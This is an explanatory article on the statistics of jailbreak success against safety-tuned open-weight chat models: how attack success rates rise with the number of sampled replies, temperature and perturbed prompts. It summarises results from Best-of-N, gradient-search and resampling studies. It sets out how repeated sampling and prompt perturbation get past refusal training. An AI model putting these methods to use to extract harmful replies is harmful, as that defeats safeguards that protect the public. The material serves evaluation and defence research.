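# How jailbreak success rates depend on the number of samples and the sampling temperature in safety-tuned open-weight chat models

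## What is being measured: refusals, random replies and attack success rate

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages in conversation. After the main stage of training, which teaches the model to predict text, developers usually train it further to decline requests for harmful help, such as writing malware. A model with this extra training is safety-tuned, and a reply that declines is a refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) attributes refusals largely to fine-tuning on preference judgements made by people or by other models.

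A jailbreak is any method that gets a safety-tuned model to give a harmful answer despite its training. The simplest is to repeat the request. This can work because chat models normally pick their words at random, according to probabilities they compute, so a model that refuses once may comply on the tenth or the thousandth try. Researchers measure a jailbreak's success with an attack success rate (ASR), which depends on how many replies they sample for each request and on the sampling temperature, a number that controls how random the word choices are.

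### Open weights and control of the settings

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose parameters anyone can download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people run such models on their own computers or cloud accounts, where the developer cannot recall the copies and has difficulty monitoring their use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with hosted models, whose provider can enforce consistent parameters and watch how customers use them. A host can also filter incoming messages and outgoing replies. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out these filters, and the remaining safeguard is then the model's refusal training. Fine-tuning can remove that training too, whereas repeated sampling leaves the model exactly as the developer released it.

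Ollama, a program that runs language models, gives users this control through ordinary settings. Its *Modelfile Reference* lists the temperature (0.8 by default), several truncation settings that exclude improbable tokens, the seed for the random number generator, and the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. No provider counts the replies, so users can generate as many as their time and computing power allow.

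Evaluation settings change the measured success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one automated attack against Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable configurations. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests with Meta's recommended prompt format and on 47% without a system prompt. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the permitted length of a reply could shift success rates by up to 30% under the text-matching judges that earlier researchers used. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the settings are reported with it.

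### How a model draws a reply

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole reply y to a request q as a product over its tokens:

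P(y | q) = Π_t P(y_t | q, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the token at step t. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a random choice early in the reply affects everything after it.

Temperature enters where scores become probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. This is the softmax function. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels the sum and leaves exp((z_i − z_j) / T). The odds between two tokens at temperature T are therefore their odds at T = 1, raised to the power 1/T. Temperatures above 1 pull the odds towards even, and temperatures below 1 widen them.

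*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives a harmless example, a sentence about rainbows that stops just before the word "light". At T = 1 the model assigns "light" 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%, odds of about 76 to 1. At T = 3 the odds shrink to the cube root of that, roughly 4 to 1, with "light" at 34.4% and "sunlight" at 8.1%. The six tokens in the example together hold 99.9% of the probability at T = 1 but only about 54% at T = 3, so nearly half of the draws at T = 3 would land on tokens that together had about 0.1% at T = 1.

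As T approaches 0, the probability of the most probable token approaches 1. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. In principle, a greedy model always gives the same reply to the same request, so a hundred attempts provide no more information than one. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found small departures from this in practice. Across five seeds at T = 0, the label on the reply changed for between 5% and 12% of requests, depending on which of four open-weight models produced it. Larsen attributes this to inconsistent labelling and, probably, to the floating-point arithmetic of graphics processors.

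High temperatures give weight to a long tail of tokens that make no sense in context. Truncation removes improbable tokens before the draw, and the common methods differ in where they cut:

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the leading token's.

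The software then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. In the rainbow example at T = 3, top-p raises "light" only from 34.4% to 38.2%, because so many unlikely tokens fit within its limit. Min-p leaves just two candidates, "light" at 80.9% and "sunlight" at 19.1%. Two experiments that both report T = 3 may therefore have sampled from very different distributions. Truncation also gives zero probability to any reply that needs an excluded token, so no number of attempts will produce it.

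### From replies to a success rate

A request is one harmful goal in a test set. An attempt is one reply the model samples for that request, which a judge then labels as harmful or not. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compare three kinds of judge: a keyword check that counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that follows written scoring instructions. Any of these judges can be wrong, and false positives matter more as the number of attempts grows.

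The sample budget, N, is the number of attempts per request, and ASR@N is the share of requests for which at least one of the N attempts succeeds. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, define it as an expected value. For a single experiment with M requests, let s_ij equal 1 if attempt j on request i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The estimate is then

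ASR@N = (1/M) Σ_i max(s_i1, s_i2, …, s_iN)

A request counts as a success in ASR@N if at least one of its N attempts succeeds, so further successes on the same request don't change the score. The share of requests with no success after N attempts is 1 − ASR@N, and plotting this share against N gives the failure curve.

ASR@N is easy to confuse with the share of replies that are harmful. Suppose an experimenter draws 20 replies to each of 10 requests and finds that 12 of the 200 are harmful. The share of harmful replies is 6% regardless of which requests they answer, but ASR@20 depends on how many of the 10 requests received at least one harmful reply.

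| Where the 12 harmful replies fall | Harmful replies | Requests with at least one | ASR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 on one request | 6% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| Nine on one request, one on each of three others | 6% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Two on each of two requests, one on each of the other eight | 6% | 10 of 10 | 100% |

The estimated ASR@1, the success rate for a single attempt, is 6% in every row, though the models behave differently. The model in the top row has one serious gap in its refusals, while the model in the bottom row almost always refuses but can occasionally fail on any prompt.

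Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that "attack success rate" (ASR) suggests a fraction of attacks, whereas the published figures give a fraction of goals. They also show that comparisons can mislead when they ignore N. In one comparison on Llama 2 13B, a method that varied the decoding settings scored 89% and its rival 31%, but the first was allowed 392 replies per request and the second only one. Authors use "Top-1", "best-of-K", "many-trial" or "cumulative" ASR, not always consistently, for rates that count a request once any attempt succeeds. Mazeika and colleagues originally defined ASR for a given behaviour as the percentage of test prompts that elicit it under greedy decoding, which does not account for repeated draws.

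Some experimenters stop sampling a request after its first success. This saves computation and leaves ASR@N unchanged, but they then lack the full count of harmful replies, which is the simplest way to tell the rows of the table apart.

### The test sets

Most of the requests come from a few public collections. AdvBench, from 2023, contains 520 harmful instructions written by a language model. HarmBench contains 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories, from cybercrime to copyright violation, and 400 of the behaviours are text-only. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, pairs 313 forbidden questions with a judge that gives a refusal 0 and scores any other reply from 0 to 1 by how specific and convincing it is. Experimenters choose a threshold to convert such a score into a success or failure; Nguyen, Menon and colleagues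 count anything above 0.5 as a success.

AdvBench is repetitive. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in it, about 5% of the set. Experimenters therefore often remove repeated requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests without the near-duplicates, and Larsen pooled AdvBench with the textual part of HarmBench and kept 876 requests after removing repeats.

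The number of requests limits the precision of any ASR. With 50 requests, each one changes the ASR by two percentage points. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that 75 successes on 150 requests give a 95% interval of about 42% to 58%. Drawing more replies per request does not remove this uncertainty, which comes largely from the choice of requests.

### Three ways of spending a budget

An experimenter who has N attempts at a request can resample it unchanged, using the same wording and settings in a new conversation each time so that only the random draw differs. Another option is to make N perturbed copies, each with the wording randomly altered, and draw one reply to each. Hughes and colleagues made this approach well known in 2024 as Best-of-N Jailbreaking. A person or program can also revise the request after each reply, based on what it revealed. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues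 describe all such plans by the number of prompt versions and the number of replies to each version. Resampling uses one version with N replies, while perturbed copies are N versions with one reply each.

With resampling and with perturbed copies, the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next, so Feng and colleagues treat the attempts as independent draws, each with the same probability p of success on a given request. For an unchanged request, p reflects the randomness of the reply and any randomness in the judge. For perturbed copies, p also averages over the random alterations, so the same model and request will generally have a different p under each method.

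The experiment must still be set up with some care for the attempts to be independent. A second plea in the same conversation is not a fresh attempt, because the model's next reply depends on everything above it, including the earlier refusal. If an experimenter makes one perturbed copy of the request and draws fifty replies to it, all fifty share whatever advantage that copy has, so they are independent given the copy but not given the original request alone.

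The assumption fails entirely when prompts are revised between attempts, because each new version depends on earlier results, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues note. The chance of success can rise as the search improves or stay low after a poor start, so no single p describes the sequence. The success rate after N replies therefore reflects the quality of the search as well as the model's behaviour. Counting replies also understates the computation that revision uses, because it leaves out the programs that rewrite and assess the prompts.

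## How small chances add up over repeated attempts

Suppose that one attempt on a request succeeds with probability p and therefore fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, their failure probabilities multiply, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. In every other case at least one succeeds:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues work through an example in which every attempt, from the first to the 400th, has a 1% chance of success (p = 0.01). The chance that 90 attempts all fail is 0.99^90, or about 0.40, so the chance of at least one success is about 60%. With 400 attempts, it rises to about 98%.

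The chances nearly add at first, so ten attempts at 1% each give a 9.6% chance of at least one success. Later attempts add less because some of them succeed on requests where an earlier attempt already had. When p is small, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is close to 1 − e^(−Np), so it depends almost entirely on the product Np. It is about 63% when N = 1/p and about 95% when N = 3/p. A request with p = 0.0001 therefore needs 10,000 attempts to reach the same chance that a request with p = 0.01 reaches in 100.

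The probability that all attempts at a request fail decreases exponentially with the number of attempts, so a fixed number of extra attempts cuts it by the same factor each time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, every 69 extra attempts halve it.

Experimenters don't know p and have to estimate it from a limited run. Putting that estimate straight into the formula gives answers that are too low on average, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out. They use an unbiased estimator that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for code-writing models. For a run of n attempts with c successes, it is the share of all possible N-attempt selections from the run that contain at least one success:

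1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

Here C(n, N) is the number of ways to choose N attempts from n. If a run of 100 attempts contains one success, the estimate for N = 50 is exactly 50%, since half of the possible selections of 50 attempts include that success. The simple formula with p = 1/100 gives 39.5%. The estimator works only when N is at most n.

### From one request to a whole test set

ASR@N is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over the requests in a test set, where each request has its own p. This average can behave very differently from the formula for a single request.

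Two models can both have an ASR@1 of 5% but very different values of ASR@100, and an evaluator who tried each request once could not detect the difference. If the first model has p = 0.05 for every request, its ASR@100 is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. If the second always complies with 5% of the requests and never complies with the others, its ASR@100 is still 5%, because repeating a request never changes the result.

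These two cases are also the limits for any model with an ASR@1 of 5%, whose ASR@100 must lie between 5% and 99.4%. The upper limit holds because, at a fixed N, raising p increases the chance of success by less and less. Spreading the values of p apart while holding their average constant therefore lowers ASR@N. For example, two requests with p = 0.01 and p = 0.19 have an average p of 0.10. After ten attempts their chances of success are 9.6% and 87.8%, which average 48.7%, whereas the formula with p = 0.10 gives 65.1%. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) makes the same point about repeated attempts at ordinary tasks, where a forecast from average accuracy is too high.

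Real models probably fall between the limits, with some requests that succeed often, some rarely and some almost never. Suppose half of the requests have p = 0.1, a quarter have p = 0.01, an eighth have p = 0.001 and so on, with each group half as large as the one before and its p ten times lower. This graded model has an ASR@1 of 5.3%, close to that of the other two. The table gives the share of requests with no success after N attempts.

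| Attempts (N) | Every request has p = 0.05 | 5% always succeed, the rest never | Graded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 94.7% |
| 10 | 59.9% | 95% | 64.9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% | 32.9% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 95% | 16.5% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 95% | 8.2% |

The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of attempts, because the spread of p matters as well as its average. Feng and colleagues found this with HarmBench requests to GPT-4.1-mini, a closed model. Randomly altering the text had a lower ASR@1 than a rival attack but a higher success rate by N = 15.

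### Why the average can follow a power law

In the graded model, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves the share of requests that have not yet been jailbroken. This is a power law, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a given factor always cuts that share by a constant factor. Exponential decay is much faster because adding a fixed number of attempts is enough to cut the share by a constant factor.

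In 2024, Brown and colleagues reported power laws of this kind in measured data for mathematical problems, and Hughes and colleagues did so for jailbreaks. In both cases the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell roughly as aN^(−b), where a and b are constants. Schaeffer and colleagues found this puzzling because the formula for a single request predicts exponential decay. They replotted the data separately for each of 128 mathematical problems that a family of small language models had attempted and each of 159 HarmBench requests put to several chat models. Every item followed the exponential pattern, even where the average followed a power law.

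They attribute this to the hardest requests, which dominate the average once N is large. After 1,000 attempts in the graded model, practically every request with p = 0.1 or p = 0.01 has succeeded at least once, so the remaining failures come from requests with p = 0.001 or less. After 10,000 attempts, most requests with p = 0.001 have succeeded too, and the remaining failures come mainly from requests with even smaller p. Each request's failure probability falls exponentially with N, but the requests that have yet to succeed have smaller and smaller values of p.

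Schaeffer and colleagues turn this into a theorem about the density of p across requests, written f(p). The area under f between two values is the share of requests whose p lies between them. Averaging the single-request formula gives

1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

The theorem has two directions:

- **From the density to the curve.** If f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0, with C and b positive, then for large N the failure curve approaches C·Γ(b)·N^(−b).
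- **From the curve to the density.** If the failure curve approaches A·N^(−b) for large N, and f is reasonably smooth near 0, then f(p) must behave like [A/Γ(b)]·p^(b−1) as p approaches 0.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and Γ(b) is a constant here. Schaeffer and colleagues state the theorem for −log(ASR@N) instead of 1 − ASR@N, but the two are nearly equal when success rates are high. They are 0.105 and 0.100 when ASR@N is 90%.

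The first direction has a short proof. For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is negligible unless p is of the order of 1/N or smaller. Only the part of f near zero then matters, so we can replace f with C·p^(b−1). Substituting u = Np, as *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also does, takes a factor of N^(−b) outside the integral and leaves the constant C·Γ(b).

The requests that survive N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the density has the stated form, the share of requests with p below any small threshold is proportional to that threshold raised to the power b, so a threshold of 1/N gives a share proportional to N^(−b). Conversely, if a failure curve truly follows a power law at large N, the density must have this form near p = 0, and the curve's exponent determines how quickly the share of requests below a threshold shrinks as the threshold approaches 0.

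### What the exponent means

The exponent b determines how quickly the share of requests not yet jailbroken falls as attempts increase. With b = 1, doubling the attempts halves that share. Halving it takes four times as many attempts with b = 0.5 and sixteen times as many with b = 0.25. The graded model has b = log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted exponents between 0.26 and 0.49 to Hughes and colleagues' text attacks on six closed models.

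A small b means that many requests have p near zero. As p approaches 0, the density rises without limit if b is below 1, levels off at a positive value if b equals 1, and falls to zero if b is above 1. A low exponent means that the last requests succeed slowly as attempts increase, but it doesn't mean the model is safe, because the model can still have complied with most requests in the first few attempts.

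Whether failures follow a power law depends on how common very small values of p are. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of failures is exactly 1/(N + 1), which is a power law with b = 1 at large N. If the even spread starts above zero, no request is extremely hard and the share of failures falls exponentially. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes an intermediate case in which p can be arbitrarily small but very small values are exponentially rare, so failures fall faster than any power of N. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data to a lack of hard requests. Llama 3 8B, the only open-weight model in the comparison, was jailbroken on every request within the sampling budget, and its failure curve fell faster than a power law.

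Requests with p exactly zero have the opposite effect. If a tenth of the requests can never succeed, the failure curve levels off at 10%, however many attempts the experimenter makes. Truncating the vocabulary during sampling can create such requests. Without truncation, p may be tiny but not exactly zero.

The theorem doesn't explain why a test set should have the right density. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark builders deliberately include tasks of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers may be more interested in reporting a power law than an irregular curve. If either is right, the exponent partly reflects which requests people chose to test or which results they chose to report, and the same model could have a different exponent on a different test set.

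### The Beta distribution

To get numbers for a whole curve, researchers often assume that p follows a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of densities between 0 and 1, proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), with two positive parameters α and β. Near p = 0 the second factor is close to 1, so the density behaves like p^(α−1) and α takes the place of the exponent b. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, derived a power law this way for repeated attempts at difficult tasks, and Feng and colleagues apply the idea to jailbreaks. Their exact formula for the failure curve is

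1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

and for large N it simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation, which makes the constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) about 1.69. At N = 100, the failure rate is 1.69 × 100^(−0.4), or about 27%, so the ASR is 73%. At N = 1,000, the failure rate is about 11% and the ASR is 89%. The table compares these figures with the exact values and with those for a second Beta distribution that has the same average p.

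| Attempts (N) | ASR@N, α = 0.4, β = 4, large-N formula | ASR@N, α = 0.4, β = 4, exact | ASR@N, α = 2, β = 20, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | meaningless (negative) | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 32.7% | 40.7% | 54.8% |
| 100 | 73.2% | 73.6% | 97.1% |
| 1,000 | 89.3% | 89.4% | 99.96% |

The simplified formula is a poor approximation at ten attempts but is accurate to within half a percentage point at a hundred. For small numbers of attempts, Feng and colleagues replace N with N + β + (α − 1)/2, which gives 40.7% at N = 10, matching the exact value.

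Both distributions give an ASR@1 of 9.1%, because the average of a Beta distribution is α/(α + β). With α = 2, very hard requests are scarce, and only about one request in 2,500 has still not succeeded after 1,000 attempts, compared with more than one in ten with α = 0.4.

The Beta distribution also gives the chance that a request will succeed on the next attempt after repeated failures. After n failures and no successes, Feng and colleagues' updating rule turns the distribution for that request into a Beta with parameters α and β + n, so the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + n). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, this probability is 9.1% for the first attempt, 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because a long run of failures is evidence that the request was hard from the start. The model does not become more resistant, since p for each request is constant.

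### What the formulas assume

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, state the central assumption that each attempt on a request is an independent draw with the same probability of success, strictly between 0 and 1. This rules out revising the prompt between attempts. It also rules out reusing one random seed, because the software may then return the same reply each time.

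Drawing several replies to each perturbed copy changes the calculation, so *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) treats the number of copies and the number of replies per copy as separate budgets. Suppose the chance that a reply succeeds, p, is 0.2 for half of the possible copies of a request and 0 for the other half, for an average of 0.1. Ten randomly chosen copies with one reply each give a 65% chance of at least one success. One copy with ten replies gives only 45%, because half the time the experimenter picks a copy that never works. Both plans use ten replies, so the total number of replies is not enough to apply the formula.

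The settings must stay fixed too, because p changes with them. An experimenter who makes N₁ attempts under one configuration and N₂ under another can still multiply the failure probabilities, and the chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − p₁)^N₁ · (1 − p₂)^N₂. The resulting curve depends on how the experimenter divides the attempts between the two configurations, and no single p describes it.

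The jailbreak data behind the theorem's best-known application do not fully meet these conditions. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues explain that Hughes and colleagues sampled in batches of 60 and stopped sampling a request after a success or after 10,000 attempts. Early stopping distorts estimates of p. For example, a request with p = 0.01 that happens to succeed on its 20th attempt appears to have p = 0.05. Schaeffer and colleagues regard this as a minor correction that does not affect the theorem, but they suspect it explains why their two methods of estimating the exponent agreed less well for jailbreaks than for mathematics.

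A power law in N also requires an unlimited supply of ever harder requests, but a test set contains a fixed number. With M requests, the failure curve is an average of M exponentials. Biroli notes that once N is large enough, the hardest request accounts for nearly all the remaining failures, and the curve falls as (1 − p_min)^N / M, where p_min is that request's p. A power law can therefore describe a real test set only over a middle range of N, after the easy requests have nearly all succeeded and before the hardest one dominates. Even within that range the exponent may drift, as it does in Biroli's model, where p is approximately log-normal.

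## What repeated sampling has found in open-weight models

### Unchanged requests

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues drew 100 replies from Llama 2 7B to each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests at T = 0.8, Ollama's default. When they drew one reply per request, none of the 50 requests succeeded. With 100 replies, half of the requests succeeded at least once according to their strictest judge, a Qwen3 model using StrongREJECT's scoring instructions. The figure was 80% and 100% with their other two judges, and about 42% in an informal check by hand.

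Both the 0% and the 50% are imprecise because they come from only 50 requests. A model with an ASR@1 of 6% would produce no successes in 50 single replies about one time in twenty, and 25 successes on 50 requests give a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 64%. The rise is still far too large to be chance. The experimenters also truncated the sampling distribution (top-k 40, top-p 0.9), which may have ruled out some harmful replies.

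Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used a hundred times as many samples. They drew 10,000 replies at T = 1.0 to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests from each of five models, for a total of more than 15 million replies. They counted a reply as harmful if StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored it 0.75 or higher. The table compares the results with those from a single greedy reply per request.

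| Model | Harmful greedy reply | At least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo 3, 0.3% is one request out of 313, and 17.9% is 56 requests. The other 257 requests failed on all 10,000 attempts. If a request's per-attempt success probability, p, were 0.0003, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so p is probably below 0.0003 for most of these requests. The experiment doesn't show whether it is 0.0001 or practically zero.

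The two columns differ in decoding as well as in the number of replies, so the switch from greedy decoding to T = 1.0 could explain part of the rise, though probably only a small part. Across all their experiments, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found success rates of 16.4% for greedy replies and 14.1% for single sampled replies, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Four of the five models looked almost equally safe on the greedy test, with one to five failures each, but after 10,000 replies per request their jailbreak success rates ranged from 18% to 74%. At small budgets, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B. After 1,000 replies per request, it gave harmful replies to more, and by 10,000 the gap had reached ten percentage points.

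Beyer and colleagues took the first 100 HarmBench requests and drew 1,000 replies to each at T = 0.7, without truncation. They also used the StrongREJECT judge, but counted any score above 0.5 as a success. Two of their four models have extra defences. One is a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a form of training that disrupts the model's internal computation when a harmful answer begins to form. The other is a "deeply aligned" Llama 2 7B, which its developers trained to return to refusing even after it has started to comply.

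| Model | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 19% | 32% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 0% | 2% | 4% | 9% |

These figures come from an appendix, but the paper's main text reports 46% after 50 replies and 65% after 1,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets conflict. At T = 0.7, the appendix reports 44% after 100 replies, which is incompatible with 46% after 50 because ASR@N cannot fall as N rises. At T = 1.0, it reports 71% after 1,000 replies, not 65%. The 46% figure may be a copying error, since the paper also gives it as the success rate for 50 replies to prompts that an automated attack had already altered. The appendix figures are safer to use because they form a consistent series.

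Success rates in this table rise substantially but slowly as the number of replies grows. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests with no success falls from 88% to 69%, 56% and 39%, so each tenfold increase in replies removes only 20% to 30% of the remaining failures. This corresponds to a power-law exponent b of roughly 0.1 to 0.15 for the failure curve, well below the 0.26 to 0.49 that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted to perturbed copies of requests on closed models. Many requests evidently have a very small p under their original wording.

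For Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point of the curve also differed widely between experiments. The success rate for a single reply was 12% here, while the rate with greedy decoding was 1.6% on the StrongREJECT requests. Both experiments used the same judge with different thresholds, so the choice of requests probably accounts for much of the difference.

### Repeating a prompt that already carries an attack

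In most of their experiments, Beyer and colleagues ran an automated attack on each request, saved the altered prompts it produced, and then drew many replies to them at T = 0.7. One of the attacks is a gradient search, which uses the model's parameters to optimise a string of text that accompanies the request. After 250 steps of this search, the success rates for one reply and for 50 replies were as follows.

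| Model | ASR@1 | ASR@50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 4% | 52% |

It may seem odd that a prompt optimised for hundreds of steps still fails most of the time on a single reply. The judge's scores help to explain it. They fall into three approximate clusters: refusals, replies that comply but are incomplete or irrelevant, and replies that are actually harmful. The per-attempt probability is therefore a product of two others:

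p = P(no refusal) × P(harmful, given no refusal)

Beyer and colleagues found that the gradient search mainly raises the first factor. The second hardly changed during the attack, except on the deeply aligned Llama 2. An attacked model therefore refuses less often but still gives many useless answers, and drawing more replies raises the chance that at least one is harmful.

The researchers also asked how much of an attack's success comes from improving the prompt and how much from the extra replies sampled during the search. At each step, they sampled 50 replies to the current prompt and compared the success rate with that of the first prompt. Of five attacks, only the gradient search consistently improved its prompts, though an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request did so to a lesser extent. In the other three, later prompts were not much better than the first on most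 models, so success attributed to revising the prompt may come largely from the number of attempts.

### Why Gemma and Llama change places

Gemma 3 1B looks more robust to the gradient search than Llama 3.1 8B when each model gives one reply per request, with attack success rates of 20% and 37% respectively. The order reverses with 50 replies per request, when the rates are 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama. Beyer and colleagues attribute the reversal to Gemma's tendency to produce rare but severely harmful replies.

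The distribution of p across requests helps explain the change. ASR@1 is the average of p, whereas ASR@50 depends mainly on how many requests have a p above about 1/50. If requests with no success in 50 replies contribute almost nothing to the average, Llama's ASR@1 of 37% comes from 79% of requests, with an average p of about 0.47. Gemma's 20% comes from 87% of requests, with an average p of about 0.23. Gemma therefore fails at least once on more requests than Llama does, but on average it fails less often on those requests.

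The evidence that Gemma caught up with Llama is stronger than the evidence that it overtook it. With 100 requests per model, an eight-point gap at these levels is only about one and a half standard errors if the two sets of results are treated as independent. A comparison across all five attacks provides some more evidence.

| Type of attack | Gemma 3 1B, ASR@1 to ASR@50 | Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1 to ASR@50 |
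|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 25% to 73% | 32% to 65% |
| Gradient search with feedback from a judge | 37% to 84% | 37% to 68% |
| Genetic search | 61% to 96% | 71% to 96% |
| Beam search | 9% to 27% | 21% to 52% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 18% to 44% | 12% to 36% |

The figures for the plain gradient search differ from the earlier ones, probably because Beyer and colleagues equalised computation when they compared models of different sizes, but the models' ranking still changes. When the search also uses a judge's feedback, a tie at one reply becomes a gap of 16 points at 50, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The other three rows show no reversal. Gemma remains more robust under beam search and less robust under rewriting, while the two models become about equal under genetic search because both are close to 100%. On unchanged requests, Gemma remains more robust up to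 1,000 replies. Whether the ranking changes therefore depends on the attack as well as the models.

The ranking of attacks also depends on the number of replies sampled. Beyer and colleagues tested a second version of the gradient search with a different optimisation target. On Llama 3.1 8B, its success rate was 29% with one reply, against 37% for the standard version, but 84% with 50 replies, against 79%. On Gemma, its success rate rose from 6% with one reply, less than a third of the standard version's rate, to 79% with 50.

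Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on Vicuna 7B, an early open-weight chat model, using their StrongREJECT-style judge. They compared an attack that sets the request in a fictional scenario with one that repeatedly rewrites it. The fictional attack had a success rate of 32% with one reply, compared with 64% for the rewriting attack with up to 25 replies spread over five separate searches. When both had at most five replies, the fictional attack's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. The second comparison is fairer, but it does not isolate the effect of the number of replies, because the rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one.

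### Perturbed copies

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) generated up to 10,000 perturbed copies of each of 159 HarmBench requests and sampled one reply to each copy at T = 1. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers checked every flagged reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the harmful request, even if the information was incomplete.

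Their three open-weight results were:

- 94% on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which the researchers call Llama 3 in describing the set-up and Llama 3.1 in giving the result.
- 52% on Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers.
- 87% on DiVA, a model built from Llama 3 8B that takes spoken requests. For this test they altered the sound of the recordings and stopped at 7,200 copies.

The 94% probably understates the share of requests for which the first model can be jailbroken. Sampling for each request stopped at the first reply that GPT-4o flagged and that passed some automatic filters. If the researchers later rejected that reply, they counted the request as a failure, even if thousands of attempts remained. Hughes and colleagues say this is why Llama's curve levels off at high N. It may also be why Schaeffer and colleagues, who analysed data from the same experiments, could treat every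 request to this model as jailbroken.

Feng and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with the same 159 requests and the same temperature. They made 10,000 attempts on every request without stopping early, and judged the responses with both HarmBench's fine-tuned classifier and GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions. After 1,000 perturbed copies, the success rate was 97.6% by the HarmBench classifier and 88.0% by GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted Beta distributions imply an ASR@1 of only about 5% and 3%, respectively. By the HarmBench classifier, the success rate passed 95% after 484 attempts.

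These curves are much steeper than those for unchanged requests. The fitted exponent α was 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier and 0.54 with GPT-4.1-mini. At those values, a tenfold increase in attempts eventually removes about 85% or 71% of the remaining failures, compared with 20% to 30% in Beyer and colleagues' data for the same model. The success rates also differ. In Beyer and colleagues' data, 1,000 attempts with unchanged requests at T = 1.0 gave a 71% success rate. The requests and judges were different, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Hughes and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when they directly compared 500 replies to the original requests with replies to 500 perturbed copies. The perturbed copies gave a higher and steeper curve on every model in the comparison, which covered several closed models and DiVA.

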